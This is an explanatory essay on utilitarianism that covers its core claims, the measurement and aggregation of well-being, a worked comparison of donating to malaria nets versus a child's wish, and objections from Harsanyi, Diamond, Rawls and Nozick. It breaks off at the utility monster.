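# Utilitarianism: maximising everyone's well-being over time when consequences are uncertain

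## What utilitarianism says

Utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the right act is the one that does most for the well-being of everyone it affects, now and later, with each individual's well-being counting equally. Well-being means how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and many writers call it "welfare" or "utility". The modern theory comes from three British philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, but parts of it are much older. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*, the Chinese philosopher Mozi, in the fifth or fourth century BCE, urged followers to care impartially for everybody and judged customs such as lavish funerals by whether they did any good. Bentham argued on grounds of utility for votes for women and against slavery and the death penalty. Utilitarian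 ideas have since influenced economics and public policy, and philosophers still argue fiercely about them.

### Four elements and an instruction

The definition combines four claims with an instruction to maximise. Separating these five parts is useful because someone who rejects a utilitarian verdict may reject only one of them.

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Suppose someone has promised a charity to pay for a sick child's holiday and now wants to spend the money on something else. Most people would treat the promise itself as a reason to pay. A consequentialist considers only the effects of breaking it, such as the child's disappointment and the charity's loss of trust in its donors. Those effects may well be bad enough to make breaking the promise wrong, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*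 explains, the past promise has no weight of its own.

The next claim, welfarism, is that well-being is the only thing of value in itself. Freedom, knowledge, equality and wild places matter to a welfarist because of what they do for the lives of beings who can fare well or badly. If a rare orchid died out and no such being were ever worse off, a welfarist would see no loss. Welfarism doesn't specify what well-being consists of, and welfarists disagree about whether it is pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of good things.

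Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal amounts of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. The usual slogan is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Mill credited it to Bentham, but Tim Mulgan notes in *Utilitarianism* that the exact words do not appear in any of Bentham's surviving writings. Many moral theorists accept some form of impartiality, but Mulgan points out that utilitarians go further than most by applying it across species and time as well as between living people. They are also suspicious of any moral principle that favours the person who believes in it.

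Aggregation means adding up the gains and losses of different individuals into one total. Suppose happiness is measured on a scale from −10, as miserable as possible, to 10, as happy as possible, where 0 is neutral. Ten people are each at 5, so the total is 50. A new policy would raise nine of them to 6 and lower the tenth to −9. The total would fall to 45, so a utilitarian would oppose the policy even though nine people in ten gain from it. The best-known summary of the theory, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the size of the majority decides the question. Bentham helped popularise the phrase but later dropped it for this reason, preferring to speak only of the greatest happiness.

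Utilitarianism requires people to maximise total well-being. Of all the acts open to a person, only the one with the highest total is right, and every other act is wrong, even if it does a lot of good. Someone could accept all four claims and still reject this requirement, holding that an act with good enough results is permissible.

Most of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can drop one and keep the others. An egoist judges acts by their consequences for well-being but counts only one person's. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off still adds up well-being but doesn't weight everyone's equally. The philosopher G. E. Moore kept consequentialism but counted beauty and knowledge, as well as pleasure, as good in themselves. Mulgan treats consequentialism, welfarism and neutrality about time as essential to utilitarianism. On this view, utilitarians can still disagree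 about whether to maximise and what well-being is.

### The classical version

Classical utilitarianism, the version philosophers associate with Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, has two further commitments. One is hedonism, the view that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The other is the total view, on which one population is better than another if it contains more total well-being, so adding a good life is an improvement. On this view, a population of twenty people at 5 on the scale above (a total of 100) is better than one of ten people at 8 (a total of 80), although its average is lower.

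Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) was the first systematic account of utilitarianism. Bentham judges every action by its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of those it affects, and lists seven features by which to value a pleasure: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, likelihood of leading to more pleasure, freedom from accompanying pain, and the number of people who share it.

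In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill wrote that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", and defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Unlike Bentham, he thought some kinds of pleasure were better in quality than others.

Sidgwick gave the most careful statement of the three in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874): the objectively right conduct in any circumstances is whatever will produce the most happiness on the whole, counting everyone whose happiness it affects. By greatest happiness he meant the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure.

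The three disagreed about some of what is now called classical utilitarianism. Mill's phrase "in proportion" suggests that rightness comes in degrees, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explicitly rejected a requirement to maximise. Classical utilitarianism is best understood as a reference point, a complete and definite set of claims from which actual utilitarians depart in various ways.

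### The theory as a formula

For any act *a* that a person could do, the total well-being is

W(*a*) = Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ(*a*)

Here *i* runs over every individual, *t* runs over all times, and wᵢₜ(*a*) is individual *i*'s well-being at time *t* if the person does *a*. The right act is the one with the largest W.

The formula is consequentialist because it ranks acts by W alone, and welfarist because W contains only well-being. It is impartial because no w is weighted, so a unit of well-being has the same value in a stranger's life as in the agent's own, and in 2126 as in 2026. The two summation signs represent aggregation. On the total view, *i* includes people who will exist only if the agent does *a*. Hedonists add that w is pleasure minus pain.

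One of Bentham's seven features, nearness in time, has no place in the formula, because a pleasure's date makes no difference to W. Most utilitarian philosophers today agree that the date should make no difference. By contrast, intensity and duration determine the size of the w terms, and the sum over *i* accounts for the number of people.

The formula also assumes that the person knows what each act will lead to. For cases where they do not, Mulgan describes a third sum, over prospects. It multiplies the total well-being in each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to give the act's expected well-being.

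### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Nobody could work out W for every act, and utilitarians do not think anybody should try. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how a person decides what to do and may be a rule or habit instead of a calculation. The formula is a criterion of rightness. Bentham proposed tallying pleasures against pains, but he thought people should normally let experience guide them, because weighing every factor before every act would take so long that they might never act.

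A person can meet the utilitarian criterion of right action without thinking about it. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to a well-chosen charity each January, out of habit, may do more good than someone who agonises over every request. The objection that no one can calculate all the consequences for everyone's well-being therefore applies to one way of deciding, and leaves open whether the criterion correctly describes which acts are right. A utilitarian still has to explain which habits to adopt and when to break them.

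### Where common-sense morality differs

Common-sense morality, the set of moral beliefs that most people use in daily life, differs from utilitarianism because it gives people some room to favour themselves and those close to them. It also treats some acts as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required. Most people think that someone who keeps their savings and takes a holiday has done nothing wrong, and that giving the savings away would be supererogatory. If only the best act is right, as maximising utilitarianism holds, nothing is supererogatory.

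Common-sense morality also forbids some acts whatever their results. If a bookkeeper moved $7,500 from a rich employer's account to a charity that saves lives, and was never caught, most people would still call it theft and therefore wrong. A utilitarian can usually agree that stealing is wrong, but only because of its effects, such as the loss of trust when thieves are caught. If the effects of this theft were good on balance, then by the formula the bookkeeper did the right thing.

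### A donor with $7,500

A donor has $7,500 and three ways to use it. The donor can buy insecticide-treated nets through the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies them in countries with high rates of malaria. The donor can pay for one wish through Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats such as theme-park trips for children with critical illnesses. Or the donor can keep the money.

Philosophers have compared these two charities for over a decade. Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, used the pair in a 2013 article, *Heartwarming causes are nice, but let's give to charity with our heads*, and gave $7,500 as the average cost of a wish. The average now appears to be higher. Make-A-Wish Greater Virginia (2026) puts it at $10,000, and its regional figures show about $1.76 million spent on 178 wishes, or roughly $9,900 each. Make-A-Wish Eastern North Carolina (2025) also reports $10,000.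 Make-A-Wish's *Frequently Asked Questions* give no national average and mention only that the cost depends on the type of wish. At $10,000 a wish, $7,500 covers three quarters of the cost. The example assumes a cheaper wish that $7,500 covers in full, which keeps the choice simple and slightly favours Make-A-Wish.

A wish does good. Eight in ten wish children in the Virginia chapter's survey reported that it helped them overcome hopelessness, depression and loneliness. The survey covers only families who received a wish, so it doesn't measure how similar children fared without one.

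The best source on nets is GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives a cost of about $6 per net and an average of $5,500 per life saved for the funding GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024. At those prices, $7,500 buys 1,250 nets and saves about 1.4 lives.

The gap between a $6 net and a $5,500 life surprises many people. GiveWell (2021) worked through an older grant in Guinea, when prices were lower:

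1. A gift of $4,500 paid for about 1,001 nets.
2. People actually used about 795 of them.
3. Each net in use covered 1.8 people on average, so the gift protected 1,431 people.
4. Without nets, about 12 of those people would have died in a year, from any cause.
5. The nets prevented about 0.6 of those deaths a year for 2.1 years, or 1.3 deaths in all.
6. Other funders respond to such gifts by moving some of their money elsewhere, and allowing for this brought the figure down to 1.0.

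Most protected people would have survived anyway, and that accounts for nearly all of the gap.

GiveWell's newest figure is lower. In May 2026 it approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and expects them to prevent 67,000 deaths, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026). That is about $4,100 per death prevented, or 1.8 lives for $7,500. But it is a forecast for campaigns from 2027 to 2029, in a country where malaria kills an unusually large share of young children. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, giving cash to poor people, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. It also worries that such a large grant could lead other funders to pull back. The example uses the $5,500 average because it is the safer figure for a donor who does not choose the country.

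Not all the lives saved are young children's. On its *Against Malaria Foundation* page for a December 2024 grant, GiveWell forecast that about 17,000 deaths would be prevented among children under five and 10,000 among older children and adults. If the donor's money follows the same pattern, the 1.4 lives saved are roughly 0.9 of a child under five and 0.5 of someone older.

At first sight the formula favours the nets by a wide margin, since 1.4 lives saved must surely add more well-being than one child's wish or one comfortable person's extra spending. To be sure of that, the donor has to answer these questions:

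1. Whose well-being counts, and how much does a saved life or a granted wish add to it?
2. Can gains and losses to different people be added, so that enough wishes would outweigh a life?
3. How much do people who live later count, including any children that a saved child goes on to have?
4. The figure of 1.4 lives is an average. How should the donor choose when a gift might save several people or nobody?
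5. Every gift has remote effects that nobody can foresee. Do they cancel out?
6. What if there are real reasons to expect good long-run effects from the nets, and real reasons to expect bad ones?
7. Should the donor calculate at all, or follow a rule?
8. If this $7,500 should go to nets, what about the next $7,500, and the one after that?
9. If the answer is more than anyone could reasonably give, can a utilitarian adopt a less demanding version of the theory?
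10. Or is the demand correct, and the feeling that it is too much a mistake?

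## Deciding who counts and measuring how their lives go

The donor first has to list everyone the choice affects. The obvious people are the child who would have died of malaria, the child with the wish, and the donor. Their families belong on the list too, because a death brings years of grief and a wish can cheer parents and siblings.

### Who counts

Utilitarians count every being that can feel because they accept welfarism, the view that only well-being matters. On this view, a being matters only if its life can go well or badly for it, which requires the ability to feel.

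Bentham applied this test to animals in a 1789 footnote, which *A Utilitarian View* reprints. He argued that a grown horse or dog reasons better than a month-old baby, so the ability to reason cannot determine who counts. The question, he wrote, is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

Singer took up the argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Drake's *Utilitarianism* (2024) summarises his view as holding that a given amount of suffering is equally bad in a human and in an animal. This doesn't mean treating the two alike, since a cow has no interest in going to school. Opponents reply that humans matter more because of their greater mental abilities. Singer answers that babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities have no greater abilities than some animals, yet nobody thinks it acceptable to experiment on them. Some critics say this comparison devalues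 disabled people's lives. But anyone who wants to leave animals out still has to name a relevant difference between all humans and all other animals. Bentham thought species no more relevant than the number of a creature's legs, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) notes that a relevant difference has not been easy to find.

The test adds farm animals, laboratory animals and wild animals to the list. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which British officials use to judge spending proposals, tells them to consider effects on the welfare of both wild and domesticated animals. The donor's choice affects animals too. Insecticide on the nets kills mosquitoes, and a saved child may grow up to eat meat. A utilitarian may leave out the mosquitoes because they probably feel nothing, but not simply because they are insects. For simplicity, the sums below include only people.

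### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers who agree about who counts may still disagree about what makes a life go well.

Hedonists such as Bentham and Mill hold that anything other than pleasure and the absence of pain is good for people only as a means to more pleasure or less pain. Exercise, for example, is good for people who dislike it if being fit gives them pleasure later.

Desire theorists hold that people's lives go better when they get what they want, whether or not they enjoy it. Some exclude desires that rest on a mistake, such as the desire to drink a glass of gin mistaken for water. A harder problem is that people also want things that don't affect their own lives. A woman may hope that a stranger she met on a train will do well. If he does and she never hears of it, it is odd to say that her life has gone better.

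Objective-list theorists name several things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge and friendship. They have to explain why each thing belongs on the list. They also have to accept that learning facts improves a person's life even if the person cares nothing about those facts.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick devised a case on which these accounts differ. A machine can give people any experiences they like. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. If the machine offers more pleasure than real life, a hedonist has to say that plugging in for life is better for the person. A desire theorist will say it is worse for anyone who wants a real life. A list theorist who counts friendship and achievement will say it is worse for everyone, unless the extra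 pleasure makes up for the loss.

Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into his experience machine, and many philosophers treated that refusal as a refutation of hedonism. They argued that if most people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them.

Later experiments have greatly weakened this argument. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to first-year students, and 66 of 79 chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored the terms of the case, for instance by worrying that it would break down. Others mentioned people who depended on them.

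People may also just prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Half of the students preferred to stay even when the real life waiting for them was that of a millionaire in Monaco. When it was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose to leave, but this is weaker evidence of the bias because almost anybody would avoid prison.

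Weijers then asked about a stranger who had already spent half their life in a machine and had nearly all their most enjoyable moments there. About 55% said the stranger should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the machine life was far more pleasant, so people who valued both reality and pleasure might still choose it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

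The encyclopedia dismisses Rowland's result because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people for their reasons, and only one of the 73 gave a reason that fitted that answer. A better objection is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice here, so even someone who was 95% sure of hedonism would choose it in case hedonism was wrong.

All this probably means that most people value contact with reality to some degree but would give it up for enough pleasure. That is some evidence against hedonism, though well short of a refutation. Utilitarians who find it persuasive can adopt one of the other two accounts of well-being.

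### The units in use

None of the three accounts provides a numerical measure of well-being. Health economists and governments use units that combine length and quality of life.

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life in full health. To score years in worse health, researchers ask members of the public how much length of life they would give up for better health. If people judge that ten years with an illness are as good as five in full health, a year with the illness scores 0.5. Death scores 0, and a state people consider worse than death scores below 0. One common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. It leaves out much of what makes a life good or bad, such as loneliness.

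The scores also depend on people imagining illnesses they may never have had. Plant, McGuire and Dupret (2022), in *The Elephant in the Bednet*, cite a study of elderly Swedes in which 1.8% had health states scored as worse than death. Of that group, 45% described themselves as happy or fairly happy.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises England's health service on which medicines are worth their price. Its threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained, up from £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026. For ultra-rare diseases it will accept £100,000 to £300,000, because companies find it hard to develop and test medicines for so few patients. A utilitarian who thinks a QALY is equally good in every patient would ask whether that money could do more good elsewhere.

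The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures loss, counting a year lost to early death as one and a year lived with a disability as a fraction of one. Researchers developed it largely for the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares diseases across the world and remains its best-known use. Like the QALY, it covers only health, but it allows no state worse than death, and Plant and colleagues argue that this favours extending lives over improving them. Researchers using it must also decide how bad death is at each age. Early versions of the study treated death at ten as the worst, but a later version treated an infant's death as worse.

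A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction, and researchers estimate statistically how much unemployment, for example, lowers the ratings. Life satisfaction covers more of life than a health score can, but babies and animals can't answer the surveys. Yearly surveys also tend to miss single events, which makes one-off benefits such as a granted wish hard to value.

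HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is based on the Treasury's value for a QALY, £70,158. The Treasury took healthy people's life satisfaction to average about 8 and a life as bad as death to score 1, so one QALY equals seven WELLBYs, each worth about £10,000. The higher figure comes from research on how life satisfaction rises with income, and £13,000 is the midpoint. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, telling the Commons in June that the new Green Book reaffirms the importance of considering well-being.

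### Where zero lies

Anyone who uses life satisfaction to value a saved life has to choose a neutral point, the level at which living is neither good nor bad for a person. The formula is

gain = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life gained

Suppose a child saved by a net lives another 60 years at a life satisfaction of 4. If the neutral point is 0, the child gains (4 − 0) × 60 = 240 points. If it is 2, the child gains (4 − 2) × 60 = 120 points. Moving the neutral point from 0 to 2 halves the measured benefit, although the child's life is the same.

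The neutral point affects only the value of extending lives. Raising someone's well-being from 4 to 5 for a year adds one point wherever the neutral point is set, so the value of granting a wish does not depend on it.

The two obvious choices for the neutral point on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale, 0 and 5, both have implausible results. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, point out that with a neutral point of 0, not even a life of constant agony could be bad. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is about 3, so a neutral point of 5 would mean that extending the average Rwandan's life was bad for that person, even though 5 seems a natural choice if people at the middle of the scale are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied.

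Survey estimates of the neutral point depend heavily on the question, so asking people doesn't settle where it lies. A survey asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what level life becomes worse than dying gave 0.56. A survey asking 128 people in Britain where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance gave 5.30. Dupret and Plant found estimates from 0.56 to 6.05, averaging 2.82, and they recommend that analysts show how their results change with the neutral point.

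### The nets and the wish

At GiveWell's average cost, the donor's $7,500 saves about 0.9 of a child under five and 0.5 of someone older. Plant and colleagues take 46 as the average age of the older group. If such a person lives to 70, the gain is 24 years. The gift therefore adds 0.9 × 60 + 0.5 × 24 = 66 years of life, and at a life satisfaction of 4 throughout the totals are:

| Neutral point | One saved child | All $7,500 spent on nets |
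|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 264 |
| 2 | 120 | 132 |
| 2.82 (survey average) | 71 | 78 |
| 5 | −60 | −66 |

The evidence about wishes is thinner, but some of it comes from a controlled trial. *The effects of the Make a Wish intervention on psychiatric symptoms* describes how researchers in Israel enrolled 66 children with cancer, aged 5 to 12, and compared those who had received a wish with those still waiting. Make-A-Wish Australia reports that the wish group had less stress, depression and anxiety, and a better health-related quality of life. Make-A-Wish commissioned the work, and these measures do not convert directly into points of life satisfaction.

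The donor therefore has to guess, and a generous guess is safest because it is less likely to undervalue the wish. Suppose the wish raises the child's life satisfaction by two points for two years, and that of three relatives by one point for one year, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7 points. This is almost certainly too high. Plant and colleagues cite a British study in which the death of a child lowered life satisfaction by only 0.72 points in the following year, and a wish is unlikely to change it by more than that.

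Even so, the nets do about 19 times as much good as the wish if the neutral point is 2, and 11 times as much if it is the survey average. Preventing deaths also prevents grief, which Plant and colleagues put at no more than about 7 points per death. That would add at most 10 points to the nets' total. The wish does more good only if the neutral point is above 4. In that case, saving a child who would spend 60 years at 4 out of 10 would be bad for the child, which few people would accept.

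Some philosophers object to counting all of the child's lost years. On the time-relative interest account, death is less bad for very young children because they have only a weak psychological connection to their later selves. In one version that Plant and colleagues work through, a five-year-old with 65 years ahead loses the equivalent of only 12 years. The same discount would cut the 120 points to about 22. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus hold that death is not bad at all for the person who dies. A classical utilitarian does not have to settle this dispute, because the total W counts all the well-being there will ever be. It falls by the well-being of the missing years whether or not the death harmed the child.

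### Comparing one person with another

These sums make sense only if a point in one person's life is worth the same as a point in another's. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that science could not justify this assumption. Economists can observe what people choose and how much they will pay, but no observation shows that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Robbins retold the story of a Brahmin who heard Bentham's theory explained and claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins found the claim offensive but thought no experiment could disprove it. He thought it was right to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but for ethical rather than scientific reasons.

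Some utilitarians accept that. HM Treasury gives a WELLBY the same value for everybody, whatever their income, and defends this as equitable. But the claim that nets do more good than wishes then rests partly on a decision about how to count.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that comparisons of different people's well-being are factual. People have similar bodies and nervous systems, so without evidence to the contrary it is reasonable to infer that similar events cause them similar feelings. People already rely on this kind of inference to conclude that others feel pain at all, so it is hard to reject it entirely when judging how much pain others feel.

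Rough comparisons are also often enough. Amartya Sen argued that we can judge the burning of Rome a loss overall without measuring the emperor Nero's pleasure exactly. The donor doesn't need an exact comparison either. With a neutral point of 2, the two gifts would be equal only if one point in the wish family's lives were worth about 19 points in the lives of people saved by nets.

Differences in how people use the scale could cause larger errors when they affect the neutral point. If people in one country would call a life at 2 barely worth living, and people in another would say that of a life at 4, no single neutral point is right for both. The donor would then need to know where the people who receive the nets place it. The only survey from African countries in Dupret and Plant's collection gave 0.56, which favours the nets, but it had only 70 respondents.

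## Adding up gains and losses across people

Even if a point of well-being is worth the same in every life, it doesn't follow that we should add the points up. The donor could instead consider only the worst-off person, or count how many people gain. Bentham told readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument in Bentham for summing. Mill was not even explicit that well-being should be summed.

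An informal argument for adding up gains starts with two bed nets, each of which spares a different child a week of fever. The fever would be equally bad for each child, so the two nets together do twice as much good as one. If each person's gain matters regardless of how other people fare, the gains add up. This leaves open whether a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off.

Impartiality implies that everyone's well-being counts equally. If Ann's well-being is 8 and Bob's is 3, swapping their positions makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If Ann's well-being counted double, the swap would lower the total from 19 to 14, even though it only changes who has which life.

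### Equal weight and unequal shares

Utilitarians give equal weight to well-being, and this often means giving people very unequal amounts of money. Extra money helps a poor person more than a rich one, and economists often describe the pattern with a logarithm:

well-being = *a* + *b* × ln(income)

On this formula, an extra dollar adds about *b* divided by income to a person's well-being, so it adds 100 times as much for someone on $600 a year as for someone on $60,000. Moving $100 from the richer person to the poorer one lowers the richer person's well-being by 0.0017*b* and raises the poorer person's by 0.154*b*, about 92 times as much. The ratio is below 100 because each extra dollar helps the poorer person slightly less than the one before.

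The formula also puts a value on the donor's third option, keeping the money. Surveys that use the 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale suggest *b* is roughly 0.3. If the donor lives alone on $60,000 and spends the $7,500 within a year, the gain is 0.3 × ln(67,500 ÷ 60,000), or about 0.035 points for one year. The gain is 7 for the wish, and 132 for the nets if the neutral point is 2.

The logarithm may understate how much more a dollar is worth to the poor than to the rich. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) estimated from happiness surveys that when income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.24%, rather than the 1% the logarithm implies. With their estimate, a dollar does about 300 times as much for the person on $600 as for someone on $60,000.

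Equal weight does not always favour the worse-off person, however. Amartya Sen pointed out that a disability may leave someone with less well-being from any given income. Suppose Bob's disability means he gets half as much well-being as Ann from the same percentage rise in income, and the two have $90,000 to share. Their total well-being is largest when Ann gets $60,000 and Bob $30,000, so Bob has both the disability and the smaller income. Many people think Bob should get at least half.

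### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for summing, using premises that do not mention addition. In his argument, "utility" is a number that comes from comparing gambles. Suppose Ann's worst possible outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. An outcome exactly as good for her as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst then has a utility of 0.6.

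The theorem has three assumptions:

1. **Individual choice.** Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking covers every pair of gambles and never runs in a circle. Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles does not change which is better. And if one gamble is better than a second, which is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
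2. **Social choice.** The ranking of gambles as better or worse overall obeys the same axioms.
3. **Unanimity.** If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

Harsanyi concluded that the social value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

V = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

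Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with almost no mathematics. Their argument for two people runs as follows, with numbers added:

1. Let V be 0 when Ann and Bob both get their worst outcomes and 1 when both get their best. Let *p* be the value of Ann getting her best while Bob gets his worst, and *q* the value of the reverse.
2. Suppose an outcome gives Ann a utility of 0.6 and Bob 0.4. Its social value, *x*, is the unknown.
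3. If Ann has 0.6 and Bob has his worst outcome, that is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of her best, and Bob gets the same either way. By unanimity its value is 0.6*p*. In the same way, Bob having 0.4 while Ann has her worst is worth 0.4*q*.
4. Now toss a coin. In the "together" gamble, heads gives Ann 0.6 and Bob 0.4, and tails gives both their worst. In the "apart" gamble, heads gives Ann 0.6 and Bob his worst, and tails gives Bob 0.4 and Ann her worst.
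5. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, so by unanimity the gambles are equally good.
6. The social ranking obeys expected utility theory, so "together" is worth 0.5*x* and "apart" is worth 0.5 × 0.6*p* + 0.5 × 0.4*q*. Therefore *x* = 0.6*p* + 0.4*q*, a weighted sum.

The theorem alone cannot guarantee that the weights *p* and *q* are equal, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding impartiality, which requires well-being to be comparable between people, as Harsanyi believed it was.

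*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) extends the theorem by proving that a social ranking that departs only slightly from unanimity is still close to a weighted sum. But unanimity is much less convincing when people disagree about the facts. Two people may both favour a duel because each is sure of winning, and their agreement is no reason to think the duel a good idea. The theorem is therefore most persuasive when everyone accepts the same probabilities.

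### Tossing a coin for a kidney

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the social-choice assumption in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, put Diamond's point in terms of one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. A hospital can toss a coin or simply give the kidney to the first patient:

| | Heads | Tails |
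|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | First patient gets it | Second patient gets it |
| No coin | First patient gets it | First patient gets it |

Every cell contains one patient with a kidney and one without, so every cell has the same total well-being. Under expected utility theory, the two options are therefore equally good. Most people think tossing the coin is better, because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

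The philosopher John Broome replied that if it is bad for a patient to lose without having had a chance, the bottom row of the table should include that harm, and tossing the coin would then have the higher total. This also explains why nobody tosses again after the coin lands heads. If all that mattered were who gets the kidney, the hospital would have as much reason to toss again as it had the first time. But the second patient has now had a fair chance, and that is part of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that there is some truth in this, but they doubt that it settles how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether anyone can always do so without contradiction.

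Another possible answer is that people value chances for their own sake. If a half chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each of two patients, tossing a coin is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney directly to one of them is worth 1. A utilitarian who adds up the value of people's prospects could then prefer the coin, but would have to give up Harsanyi's first assumption. Utilitarians who keep that assumption can still recommend lotteries in practice, since patients trust a hospital more if its doctors cannot pick favourites.

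### Is this "utility" well-being?

Sen and the economist John Weymark made a deeper objection. Even if all three assumptions are true, the theorem adds up utilities derived from people's preferences between gambles, which may differ from the well-being that utilitarians want to add up. Suppose the utility of a life is the square root of its well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.47, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's theorem can therefore prefer the equal outcome, even though a utilitarian must rank the two outcomes as equally good.

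Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the argument needs a further premise, that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more expected well-being. This premise implies that a well-being level of 5 for certain is just as good for a person as a coin toss between 10 and 0. Many people would refuse the toss. But the theorem still shows that if it is right to be neutral about risks to one person's well-being, it is also right to be neutral about how well-being is spread between people, and that if it is right to be cautious about those risks, it is also right to give extra concern to the worse off.

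Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way. Knowing that one life is better than another doesn't tell us how much better, and "how much" can be measured in different ways, just as a box "twice the size" of another may have twice the height or twice the volume. Greaves argues that before decision theory "well-being" did not pick out one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose the one derived from rankings of gambles. On this view, the dispute is a minor one about what the word means.

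If Greaves is right, the theorem supports a form of utilitarianism, but it still doesn't justify the donor's sums, which multiplied points of life satisfaction by years. No one derived those points from preferences between gambles. A donor who would refuse a coin toss between 10 and 0 has a reason to think points on this scale are not Harsanyi's units.

### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. Someone who sits through a painful dental treatment to avoid worse toothache later is better off overall, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. When one person suffers so that others gain, their gains don't compensate the sufferer, however large the total. The most familiar example is killing one person to save five.

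Utilitarians accept that the person who suffers is not compensated, but reply that the people who would otherwise miss out are separate persons too. Suppose a health service has to choose between a drug that helps a thousand patients and one that gives a single patient a larger benefit. Whichever drug it buys, somebody loses without compensation, so anyone who objects to all uncompensated losses would have to object to both choices.

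Harsanyi also tested what impartial concern for separate people requires by imagining someone who must choose between societies, with an equal chance of being each member of the one they choose. A chooser who obeys expected utility theory will pick the society with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total if the population is fixed. Rawls imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but argued that the choosers would make the worst position as good as possible.

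In one society, ten people all have a well-being of 6. In another, nine have 9 and one has 5. The averages are 6 and 8.6. Under a rule that ranks societies only by their worst position, the first is better. Someone who follows this rule gives up a nine-in-ten chance of three extra points to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing one, which is extremely cautious. Rawls would answer that the choosers have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that the rule applies to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income. But if impartiality means treating everybody's position as equally likely to be one's own, the choosers do have probabilities to use.

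### The utility monster

Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more well-being from everything than anyone else does. If an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of well-being and the monster 100, the total is highest when the monster eats all the apples. If its gains are large enough, sacrificing everyone else to it produces the highest total.

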